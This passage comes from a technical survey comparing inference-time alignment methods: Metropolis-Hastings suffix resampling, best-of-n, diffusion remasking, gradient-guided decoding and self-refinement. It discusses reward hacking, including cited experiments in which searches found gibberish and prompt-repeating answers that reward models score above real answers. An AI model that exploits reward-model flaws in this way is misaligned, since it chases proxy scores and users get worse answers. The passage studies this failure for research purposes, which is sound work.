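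QAlign leads by 7.9 points on average, but IFEval accounts for about two-thirds of that. On the other four benchmarks, QAlign averages 65.0 against 61.6, with gaps ranging from 0.3 points on MMLU-Redux to 5.4 on TruthfulQA. The table has no error bars. With 500 problems in MATH500, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2.2 points, so the 5-point gap there is only suggestive.

Weighted voting scores 49.5 on IFEval, below both plain majority voting (72.6) and best-of-n (59.3). This is strange because, as *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains, weighted voting becomes majority voting when the temperature β is very large and best-of-n when it is very small. QAlign should approach the same decision as weighted voting but scores 75.4, so at least one of the two must be far from their common limit after 1,024 samples.

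Noisy weights are one possible reason. When a few answers score much higher than the rest, they receive most of the weight and largely decide the vote. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, n weighted draws are equivalent to about n · exp(−σ²/β²) equally weighted ones. For 1,024 draws, that is about 377 when β equals σ and about 19 when β is half of σ. Since Faria and Smith tuned β only on GSM8K, the scores on IFEval may have been spread much more widely relative to β. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests* guards against this by dividing each question's scores by their standard deviation before weighting.

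Alternatively, the chain may have been the one far from the target. If the reward model is misleading on IFEval, a chain that stays near ordinary base-model outputs would do better than one that converges to the target. Reporting the average reward of each method's outputs on IFEval would help distinguish these explanations.

Even without IFEval, part of the gap may come from the acceptance rule rather than the move. In *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) compare two ways to pick one output from the same set of independent draws. One applies the Metropolis-Hastings rule to the draws in order, and the other picks a draw at random in proportion to its weight. They prove that Metropolis-Hastings gets at least as close to the target with any number of draws. On small problems where they could calculate the error exactly,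 Metropolis-Hastings had a lower error with nine draws than weighted picking had with 51 in three of five settings. But the theorem covers picking a single output, and weighted voting uses the whole set, so weighted voting may be at less of a disadvantage.

The methods also differ in computation. A chain of 1,024 steps generates about as much text as 512 independent answers, so QAlign achieved its results with roughly half the generated text. But each step has to run after the previous one. With QUEST, 128 steps took six hours for 2,000 source texts on one graphics processor, while 128 independent draws took one hour. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, accordingly describe QAlign as much more computationally demanding, while Faria and Smith calculate that it halves the computation. The delay may matter more than the token count to someone waiting for an answer.

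### Reducing hacking without changing the move

Several papers from 2026 keep independent draws and change how the search selects among them. If changing the selection is enough to stop best-of-n from declining, resistance to reward hacking is a weaker argument for suffix resampling.

Yu and colleagues tested their penalty for unfamiliar answers on up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points over plain best-of-n. But plain best-of-n had peaked at 79.3 percent with fewer answers, and the penalized version peaked at 82.6 percent, so the difference between the peaks was only about 3 points.

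Selecting by the penalty alone gave 80.3 percent at n = 512, less than a point below combining it with the reward score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model alone ended at 1.7 percent, the combination at 11.0 and the penalty alone at 22.1. Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty only on answers to GSM8K questions. Much of its benefit seems to come from preferring typical, correctly formatted answers, which is similar to what a majority vote does.

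Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, change the target to

π(y) ∝ p(y)^α · exp(w · r(y))

This method combines the power distribution with the usual reward term. The researchers choose α and the reward weight w to maximize accuracy on 200 questions with known answers, and w may be negative if the reward model is wrong more often than chance. In one test, an image-and-text model answered multiple-choice science questions, and an artificial reward favored the correct answer at a rate the researchers set. The model alone scored 63.4 percent, and following only the reward matched the reward's own accuracy. When w had to be positive, the calibrated combination fell back to about the model's own accuracy as the reward got worse. Allowing negative weights made a very bad reward useful again, because it reliably favored wrong answers.

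The model had at most five possible answers in that test, so no search was needed. A second test sampled up to 200 solutions to GSM8K problems and scored them with the average log-probabilities of four small language models. Calibrated weights usually beat best-of-n. But when Gemma-3-1B generated the solutions, the calibration gave almost no weight to Gemma and by far the most to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, so part of the gain comes from finding the best model for scoring.

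Other methods adjust how strongly the search favors high-scoring outputs. Hsu and colleagues estimate the shape of the top of the score distribution for each question, then choose between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and the more cautious linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses labeled answers to measure how often the highest-scoring answers are correct, and caps n if they are correct less often than the average answer.

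Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question, to find out how often a cap is needed. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all on programming problems. For those six, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, and the gain from soft best-of-n was within a tenth of a point of that. Over all 65 combinations, the cap gained less than one point.

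Gui and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reward model on MATH500, using answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy peaked at n = 64 and was only half a point lower at n = 256, a difference well within the error. In Faria and Smith's experiment, best-of-1,024 with a Tülu 3 reward model did 18 points worse than a majority vote on the same benchmark. The base models and budgets differ, so the results do not conflict, but QAlign's large lead over best-of-n may not carry over to other pairs of models. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a properly chosen n is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons, under mild conditions on the two models.

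These results make the choice of move look less important for reward hacking, because a cap on n, a penalty or a calibrated target can remove much of the decline without a chain. But none of the experiments includes QAlign, so they cannot show whether suffix resampling would add anything once the selection rule is sound.

Suffix resampling might still find good answers that independent sampling misses, since no selection rule can return an answer that was never drawn. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for long outputs, if the target is d nats from the distribution that supplies the draws, the number of draws has to be on the order of e^d. With far fewer, even a selector given both distributions exactly will miss much of the target. By the rough calculation above, QAlign's tuned target on GSM8K is less than one nat from the base model, so a modest number of independent draws should cover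 it. Suffix resampling has more room to help on hard questions, where high-scoring answers are rare, or with a much smaller β, although a smaller β also makes errors in the reward model more damaging.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to change only the move under one learned reward model and then measure true quality. The closest is a small test by Faria and colleagues. They generated 25,000 variations on the translation of one randomly chosen sentence, using suffix resampling and two kinds of token edit. Almost all the token edits lowered the CometKiwi-XL score, even when the sampler used the score to choose the new token. About half of the suffix resamples raised it.

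This is good evidence that suffix resampling proposes better candidates than token edits, at least for that sentence. The experiment measures only the proxy score, and it does not compare suffix resampling with full regeneration, which would also improve on an average first draft about half the time.

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, add random noise to the model's activations just before the output layer and gradually shift the noise toward values that produced high rewards. This gave higher rewards than best-of-n for the same number of samples. But the method changes the distribution the model samples from instead of reusing earlier text, and the comparison again used only the proxy score.

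A direct test would need little new software, because fixing QAlign's cut at the first token makes each step regenerate the whole response and leaves the reward model, β, acceptance rule and vote unchanged. About 512 such steps would generate as much text as the 1,024 suffix steps in Faria and Smith's experiment, so a difference in accuracy between the two chains would be due to regenerating the whole response instead of a suffix.

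## Experiments with token edits and gradient-guided changes

Faria and colleagues tested token edits on one translated sentence, changing one token at a time with candidates from a left-to-right model. Almost every edit lowered the proxy score. Other methods rewrite several tokens together, choose tokens with the help of a reward model's gradient, or use models that read the text on both sides of a gap.

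### Replacing, inserting and deleting words

The 2018 sampler CGMH generated sentences that had to contain given keywords. Each of its Metropolis-Hastings moves replaced, inserted or deleted one word. Insertions and deletions undo each other, so the sampler can reach sentences of any length.

Suppose the sampler has picked a gap in the sentence S and draws a word w to insert, in proportion to the target probability of the resulting sentence, π(S + w). Let Z be the sum of π(S + w) over all words. The sampler then proposes w with probability π(S + w) / Z, and the only way back is to delete w. Apart from the choice of position, the acceptance probability is

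A = min(1, [π(S + w) / π(S)] · [Z / π(S + w)]) = min(1, Z / π(S))

The inserted word cancels out of the acceptance ratio, so acceptance depends only on how well the gap can be filled. In "The cat sat on mat", the gap before "mat" has a large Z because "the" or "a" makes the sentence far more probable. The chain will almost always accept an insertion there and seldom delete it again. Computing Z exactly means scoring the sentence with every word in the vocabulary, so CGMH first made a shortlist using a forward and a backward language model. The chain still had to pass through every intermediate sentence, which is why such chains mix slowly.

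### Masking and rewriting

Diffusion language models start with a text made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fill them in over many steps, using the tokens already in place on both sides. The same process can edit a finished token: a program turns it back into a mask, and the model fills it again.

Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, illustrates this with the sentence "He felt very purple." The model is LLaDA2.1-mini, an open diffusion model with 16 billion parameters. One step goes like this:

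1. The model rereads the sentence and gives "purple" a probability of 0.00002.
2. This is below the program's threshold of 0.3, so the program masks the word, leaving "He felt very ___."
3. The model gives "sad" a probability of 0.12, "happy" 0.11 and "excited" 0.05, and a later step fills in the blank.

LLaDA2.1's own editing rule replaces a word directly, but only when another word has a probability above 0.5. No other word comes close to that here, so the rule leaves "purple" in place.

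A blank also misleads the model less than a wrong word does while it fills in the rest of the text. In "I went to ___ and visited the ___ Tower", the model gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.82 for the second blank. With "Japan" in the first blank, it gave "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91. In the car problem, masking the later lines that use the wrong 4 would remove the same kind of misleading evidence.

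Masking two words at once also avoids the ungrammatical sentences between "How are you?" and "How art thou?". But when a diffusion model fills several blanks in one step, it samples each word independently. If the two versions were equally likely, filling both blanks in one step would produce a mismatched pair half the time. Filling one blank per step avoids this but takes longer.

### Direct replacement compared with masking

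Yao had LLaDA2.1-mini mask tokens instead of directly replacing them, without retraining the model, and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 82.33 to 88.25 percent on CMATH, a set of Chinese elementary-school math problems, and the IFEval score rose by 1.1 points. The score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, fell from 64 to 61 percent, a difference of about five problems that could be chance. The other nine scores changed by less than half a point.

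The CMATH gain is too large to be due to chance, since masking corrected 104 wrong answers and made 39 right ones wrong. But Yao chose the masking threshold using 100 problems from the same test set, which may have inflated the gain a little. Masking did not improve results on GSM Plus, which also contains math word problems.

Most of the answers that masking corrected already had correct reasoning. Of the 194 errors under direct replacement, 155 occurred after the model had worked out the right answer but then garbled it, for instance by writing 188 instead of 18. Masking reduced these garbled answers to 91, while reasoning errors went from 39 to 38. Models that fill in many tokens at once are prone to this kind of error, so the result may matter less for left-to-right models.

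LLaDA2.1 also has little chance to repair reasoning, because it writes in blocks of 32 tokens and freezes each block when finished. With 20-token lines, it could correct line 3 of the car problem while still writing the block containing it, but not after writing the later lines that build on the mistake.

### Running the editor for longer

In *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026) tested whether many more rounds of editing help. Their sampler fills in every masked token, masks random tokens again, and repeats. It starts with nearly everything masked and masks fewer tokens once the model's answer stops changing.

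Their analysis explains this schedule. Let D be the KL divergence between correct data and the chain's current outputs. After one round,

D_new ≤ ρ · D_old + ε

where ρ is the share of the divergence that survives masking and ε is the error the model adds when it fills in the blanks. Masking more tokens lowers ρ but usually raises ε. If ρ stayed at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, repeated rounds would bring the bound down to 0.2 and no further. Heavy masking is therefore useful early on, when D is large, and light masking is better later.

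The main tests used small models trained from scratch on hard Sudoku puzzles and on 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. ReMDM is an earlier remasking method with a fixed schedule.

| Method | Sudoku, % solved | Model calls | 3-SAT, % solved | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 48.7 | 81 | 90.6 | 20 |
| Random remasking, smallest budget | 19.7 | 162 | 86.0 | 40 |
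| Random remasking, largest budget | 93.5 | 4,607 | 98.5 | 336 |
| ReMDM, largest budget | 54.7 | 20,737 | 93.5 | 641 |

Random remasking starts worse than ordinary decoding but improves steadily with more computation. At the largest budget, it makes 57 times as many model calls on Sudoku as ordinary decoding.

When the researchers masked the tokens the model was least sure of, a larger budget barely improved accuracy. For a model with extra training in correcting its own errors, a sixteenfold increase in budget raised Sudoku accuracy only from 68.7 to 69.6 percent, compared with 65.8 to 97.5 percent for random masking. This seems to contradict Yao, whose best rule masks improbable tokens. The results probably differ because the errors do. A garbled digit at the end of a solution looks improbable to the model, but the wrong digits in a Sudoku grid can make one another look probable, so a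 rule that masks only improbable tokens will never mask them.

The same sampler scored 85.4 percent on HumanEval+ with LLaDA2.1-mini, about four problems more than the published 82.9 percent for the model's own high-quality setting. Yao measured 64 percent for the unmodified model, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

These experiments show that an editor can make good use of extra computation. They don't show that editing is a better use of it than full regeneration, because they compare editors only with single decodings and other correction methods. For Sudoku, where checking a solution is trivial, a more informative baseline would be to make 57 independent attempts and check each one.

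### Adding a reward

Masked rewriting fits neatly into Metropolis-Hastings. Suppose masking turns the text y into the partly blank text z with probability q(z | y), and the model fills in z with exactly the right probabilities. The chance of starting at y under the base model, passing through z and ending at y′ is then

p(y) · q(z | y) · p(y′) · q(z | y′) / p(z)

Swapping y and y′ leaves this unchanged, so the moves already satisfy detailed balance for the base model. The acceptance rule needs only the scores:

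A = min(1, exp((r_new − r_old) / β))

This is the rule for suffix resampling without the length term. In practice it is only approximate, because a real model's fill-in probabilities may not match any single distribution over texts, as Sana and colleagues found for BERT and similar models.

*Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to partly masked texts while a diffusion model was still generating them. It steered the model with automatic scores for toxicity, sentiment, grammar and fluency. With the language model MDLM, the method scored higher on sentiment, grammar and fluency than best-of-n and three other methods did with 16 times as much computation. The comparison uses the same scores that guided the search, so it is evidence that the method can raise those scores, not that the texts are better.

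### Following the reward model's gradient

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would respond to small changes in the input. For one position in a text, let g_v be the rate at which the score rises as the input shifts toward token v. Replacing token u with token v then changes the score by roughly

r_new − r_old ≈ g_v − g_u

A single backward pass through the network gives these estimates for every token at every position. For a 100-token answer and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 5 million possible replacements. But the estimates are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change.

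*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEA, a method that represents each position as a weighted mixture of tokens. SEA takes many small, noisy steps that raise a combination of the reward and the base model's log-probability, and only then converts the mixtures into text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) introduces a competing method, GGRO, and also tests SEA with a larger model and a different reward model.

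| Measure, in percent | Tested by | Single answer | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (lower is better) | Yuan and colleagues | 66.0 | 43.9 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K accuracy | Yuan and colleagues | 32.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| MATH accuracy | Yuan and colleagues | 27.5 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | Lin and Zhang | 54.0 | 34.3 | 42.2 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | Lin and Zhang | 84.0 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
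| MMLU-Pro accuracy | Lin and Zhang | 44.1 | 52.5 | 49.9 |

None of these measures is the reward that the methods optimized, so the table gives some evidence of true quality. SEA wins all three of Yuan and colleagues' tests but loses all three of Lin and Zhang's. For the results shown, Yuan and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters, while Lin and Zhang used an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion. A gradient may help most when good answers are rare among ordinary draws, as Yuan and colleagues also argue.

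There is something wrong with the best-of-n baseline on MATH, where the results otherwise look like the best evidence for SEA. SEA raised both reward and accuracy, while best-of-64 raised reward but lowered accuracy. However, the average reward was 6.19 for single answers and only 4.84 for best-of-8, although the best of eight draws must on average score at least as high as one draw from the same distribution. The two methods probably used different sampling settings, and the best-of-n candidates seem to have been worse from the start.

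SEA also includes a self-refinement step, in which the base model is prompted to revise SEA's raw output because it can be repetitive or unfinished. With a single starting point, SEA cut harmful answers from 66.0 to 13.7 percent, and a version without the reward model still cut them to 31.2 percent. Two-thirds of the reduction therefore did not depend on the reward gradient. Yuan and colleagues credit the random exploration, but the revision step may also have contributed, since a model asked to revise a harmful answer may soften it.

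GGRO intervenes less, acting only when the base model's next-token entropy passes a threshold. It then uses the reward gradient to pick one token, inserts it, and lets the base model continue until the next uncertain point. It tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. Lin and Zhang report that GGRO matches or exceeds earlier methods, with especially large gains under adversarial attacks, though no method beat best-of-64 at avoiding needless refusals. Since the base model writes almost all of the text, GGRO is closer to block-by-block selection than to editing that preserves the text on both sides of a change.

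### Local and global search in other media

Gradient steps suit images and movements better than text, because pixel values and coordinates can change by small amounts. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient steps with a tree search. The gradient steps improve each candidate locally, while the tree search copies promising candidates, drops weak ones, or adds noise to a failing candidate and tries again from there. In two large mazes, the combination found a valid route more than 90 percent of the time and used computation more efficiently than best-of-n.

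Their image experiments show that gradient guidance can exploit flaws in the score it uses. The task was to make an unconditional image model produce a requested kind of object. An image classifier provided the proxy score, and a separate classifier measured success. When the same classifier supplied the gradients and picked the best of eight images, 35.8 percent of the results passed the separate test. Using one classifier for the gradients and another for the selection raised this to 49.2 percent, presumably because the selecting classifier could reject some images tuned to the mistakes of the classifier that supplied the gradients. Using separate classifiers might also help with text, but this experiment doesn't test that.

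### Nonsense that scores well

Token edits have no built-in limit on how far they can move text from the base model, so it matters how reward models score text that no base model would write. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that reward models score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

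| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Nonsense from the first search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Nonsense from the second search | 43.8 | 100% |

The winning texts are strings of repeated fragments, bits of code and words from several languages. A second reward model, built on Qwen, also scored nonsense higher, with means of 16.9 and 14.8 compared with 8.1 for GPT-5. Random tokens scored low, which shows that the search had to find particular patterns and that these reward models do not overrate all unfamiliar text.

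The experiment proves that such texts exist and that reinforcement learning can find them, but not that a chain of token edits would. In the first search, the finished texts' average score stayed below GPT-5's when they were cut short at any point up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full 2,048. If the score also stays low on the way from an ordinary answer to such a text, an editor that accepts small improvements will have little to guide it there.

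Milder failures are probably easier to reach. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

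The researchers also tried a true token edit, replacing words with synonyms and keeping the version that raised the reward most. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the edited answer while a judge preferred the original. With human judges, synonym attacks succeeded in 13 to 20 percent of cases across the three reward models, compared with 79 to 100 percent for the trained attacker. There were only about 50 examples per method, and model judges disagreed widely about the synonym edits. In a separate test with a gold reward model, 18.8 percent of synonym attacks succeeded, but none produced an answer whose gold score fell among the worst 5 percent of ordinary answers. Short searches over synonyms seem to find small errors in the score rather than disastrous ones, though a longer search with a free choice of words could do more harm.

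Steering every token too strongly can also make answers worse. ARGS works left to right, choosing each token by adding a reward term to the base model's log-probability. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that giving this term more weight raised the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to be wins or ties fell below 40 percent. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented the decline.

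### Do gradient methods resist reward hacking?

Lin and Zhang report that GGRO resists reward hacking better than methods that draw many samples. Their main experiments used the same Skywork reward model that scored nonsense above GPT-5's answers, so GGRO could have exploited serious errors. But GGRO inserts few tokens of its own and chooses among a limited number of continuations. It may be more resistant than best-of-64 because it selects less aggressively, regardless of what the gradient contributes.

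Yuan and colleagues used three language models to judge SEA's answers. SEA had win rates of 90 to 93 percent, compared with 71 to 76 percent for best-of-256. They also report that its KL divergence from the base model was 3.91 nats, about the same as best-of-128. That comparison is doubtful because the best-of-n figures come from the formula for whole answers, while the 3.91 is probably an average per token. In one of their examples, the divergence was around 5 nats at most positions in an answer of about 50 tokens, which would add up to some 250 nats.

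Lin and Zhang's experiment also did not reproduce the high win rates. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness, SEA's answers averaged 7.34, compared with 8.67 for best-of-64 and 8.03 for the unmodified model. Lin and Zhang attribute the low score to incoherent text, which SEA's final rewrite only partly repairs.

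## Experiments comparing self-refinement with repeated sampling at equal cost

Three rounds of self-refinement take seven model calls. The same number of calls could produce seven independent answers, and a majority vote over these is usually more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time, and its wrong attempts all give the same wrong answer. A vote over seven attempts is then right 71 percent of the time, and more often if the wrong answers differ. If self-refinement raises accuracy on such problems from 60 to 65 percent, it improves on the first draft but is less accurate than a vote over seven samples.

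### Small models on mathematics

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared self-refinement with repeated sampling on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. For the repeated-sampling baseline, Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question and calculated the accuracy of a majority vote over different numbers of them. Mirzaei then compared each of the other methods with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens, counting critiques and other text left out of the final answer.

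The table shows percent accuracy for two of the methods. Self-Refine is the standard form of self-refinement, with three rounds of critique and rewriting. In Reflexion, only when the model judges its answer wrong does it write a note on what went wrong and try again. The smallest model judged all its answers correct and never retried, so Mirzaei added a forced version that always retries three times.

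| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote, same tokens | Forced Reflexion | Vote, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

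Voting does better in all 12 comparisons, significantly so in seven after correcting for testing several methods at once. The full study has 36 comparisons, which also cover planning and debate between copies of the model, and no method is significantly better than voting in any of them. With a stricter correction across all 36, voting is significantly better in only two.

Self-Refine has exactly the same accuracy as a single answer in five of the six rows, though it generates about five or six times as many tokens. So the critiques mostly did no net harm, and the gap between Self-Refine and voting comes from what voting gained over a single answer. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) collects older results that look similar. On mathematics, Self-Refine added nothing for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points for GPT-4.

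The models were also poor at recognizing which of their own answers were correct. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight samples and compared its choice with a majority vote over the same eight. The vote scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models and 1 to 2 points higher with the largest, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap was smaller for the largest model mainly because it agreed with the majority more often. On MATH500 questions where its choice and the vote disagreed and exactly one was right, the model was right a third of the time.

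A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some longer solutions to MATH500 problems. This hurts methods that return a single answer more than it hurts voting, which can still produce the right answer when a few samples are unfinished. On the 109 questions that every method finished with the largest model, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. The models tested were also small and well behind current ones.

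### Larger reasoning models

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared independent attempts with chains of up to eight attempts, in which the model saw either its last solution or all its earlier ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a vote over independent attempts was more accurate than a chain with the same number of solutions. Independent attempts also did better on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with tests used to choose among the programs.

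On AIME, chains did better when the prompt said only "Please re-answer" than when it asked the model to look for problems in its previous response. With the critique prompt, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate as the chain went on.

Although both methods produced the same number of solutions, the independent attempts used more tokens, because models reasoned much less when they could see earlier solutions. This difference may explain part of the independent attempts' lead. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods using equal numbers of tokens. For two earlier reasoning models, independent sampling produced at least one correct answer on many more AIME problems than repeated revision did. Revision had one advantage at small budgets, because a majority vote needs at least three answers before it can help.

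### Why revision falls behind

Independent sampling ends with a vote or a selection, while a self-refinement chain usually returns its last answer. When Gu and colleagues applied the same selection rule to both, sampling's lead on programming problems narrowed but did not disappear, because the rule recovered correct programs that later revisions had broken. With a perfect selector, the lead persisted or grew, so the chains must have contained correct answers less often than the independent samples did.

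Long inputs don't seem to be the cause. When Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of the programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2 percent of them, compared with 62.2 percent without the extra text.

Programs in chains were less varied than programs written independently. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, average similarity was 0.96 within chains and 0.88 among independent programs, on a measure that gives identical texts a score of 1. In one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains, the fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical. Gu and colleagues also drew several independent programs from a prompt that already contained earlier solutions. One such program was better on average than one written from scratch, but the best of several was worse than the best of several written from scratch. Earlier answers therefore seem to raise the average and reduce the spread, and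 the spread matters more as the budget grows. Yu and colleagues' guarantee for sequential methods avoids part of this problem because it covers methods that add only high-scoring answers to the prompt, whereas these chains include wrong ones.

Models also often fail to find their own errors. Zeng and colleagues had five reasoning models continue their finished AIME solutions by appending "Wait" or "Alternatively" up to 40 times. The models corrected fewer than 10 percent of their wrong answers, and two of the five kept the original wrong answer at least 70 percent of the time. Two models, including the smallest, changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

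The same models may be able to correct such errors in text they did not write. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss an error in their own output but fix it when it appears as someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that 14 open models missed such errors 64.5 percent of the time on average, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced this rate by 89.3 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' results, where "Wait" helped little. One possible reason is that their models already write "Wait" often while reasoning, so the errors left at the end have survived several checks. Finding the error isn't always enough. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even when they had the location of their mistake.

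Missed errors and low variety are probably linked, since a model that detects no error in its answer will tend to write it again. Gu and colleagues tested better feedback by giving the chains error messages from the hidden tests that determine whether a program counts as correct. Two of three models then caught up with independent sampling. Users would not normally have those tests, but ordinary error messages can help too. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair, guided by error messages, with five independent programs on HumanEval. Repair used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens. It matched or beat independent sampling with the three stronger models but did worse with the weakest, an 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the token saving may come from stopping as soon as a program works.

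### When one attempt is too short

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite result. They tested five open models on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, with three, six or nine attempts per question. At equal token budgets, refinement chains scored higher than votes over independent attempts in 43 of 45 cases. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where a chain of six attempts scored 76.7 percent and a vote over six independent attempts scored 30.0 percent.

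The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains much of the chains' advantage. An independent attempt has to finish within the limit, but a chain can carry unfinished reasoning into the next attempt, so six attempts give it up to 24,576 tokens for one solution. Zeng and colleagues found that limits below about 16,000 tokens clearly lowered the accuracy of their reasoning models on AIME. This explanation is also consistent with the chains' leads at six attempts, which were 7 to 47 points on AIME 2025 but only 1 to 12 on GPQA, where solutions are presumably shorter. The result is still useful for people working under tight output limits, but it is weak evidence that models correct their mistakes.

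### Training a model to revise

Plain self-refinement uses a model that may never have been trained to revise. Snell and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to do so. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong solutions followed by a correct one. They favored wrong solutions worded similarly to the correct one, so that the model would learn to repair an answer instead of starting again.

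With this model, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers when the same rule picked the final answer in both cases. On a budget of 128 answers, revisions alone worked best for easy problems, while several separate chains worked best for harder ones. By dividing the budget according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256.

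That figure excludes the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times as many as the best-of-256 baseline. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute. The advantage also depends on the training and the final selection, since the trained model still changed many correct answers to incorrect ones.

Training can also teach a model to search badly. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained some small models from scratch to write out a whole search, including its wrong turns, and others to write only solutions. At equal computation, writing out the search beat best-of-n on hard Sudoku but lost on CountDown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target. The CountDown model had copied the inefficient order of the search algorithm that produced its training examples. Reinforcement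 learning later helped it find better strategies. It also made the solution-only model more accurate on single attempts, but that model then gained less from repeated sampling.

### Using confidence to decide when to revise

In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) introduce CoRefine, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small network to control the revisions. This controller uses how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were throughout a solution to choose whether to stop, re-examine the reasoning or try a different approach. Stopping protects answers that are already correct, and trying a different approach restores some of the variety that ordinary revision chains lose.

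The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four mathematics competitions. Parentheses give the number of generated tokens in millions. The filtered vote drops low-confidence answers before counting.

| Competition | Vote over 20 | Filtered vote over 20 | CoRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.6 (18.5) | 91.3 (11.9) | 90.0 (3.8) |
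| AIME 2025 | 86.7 (17.2) | 87.4 (14.0) | 86.7 (3.9) |
| BRUMO 2025 | 91.3 (17.8) | 92.0 (12.4) | 86.7 (4.0) |
| HMMT 2025 | 72.6 (17.4) | 82.0 (15.5) | 81.3 (7.3) |

CoRefine uses far fewer tokens than either voting method, with similar accuracy except on BRUMO. But the filtered vote matches CoRefine on HMMT without any revision, so the accuracy gain there probably comes from the confidence signal, and the revisions may add little besides a convenient point at which to stop.

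Jin and colleagues also report that CoRefine makes about 190 times fewer attempts than a vote over 512 answers. That vote is a poor baseline for this model because it was less accurate than a vote over 20 answers on three of the four competitions. CoRefine uses roughly as many tokens as four to eight independent answers, but the paper doesn't test a vote of that size. The controller also had an advantage because it was trained on data from 30 percent of the problems in the same four competitions. The other 70 percent were for testing, but some of the reported statistics cover all 30 problems from each competition, including those used for training.

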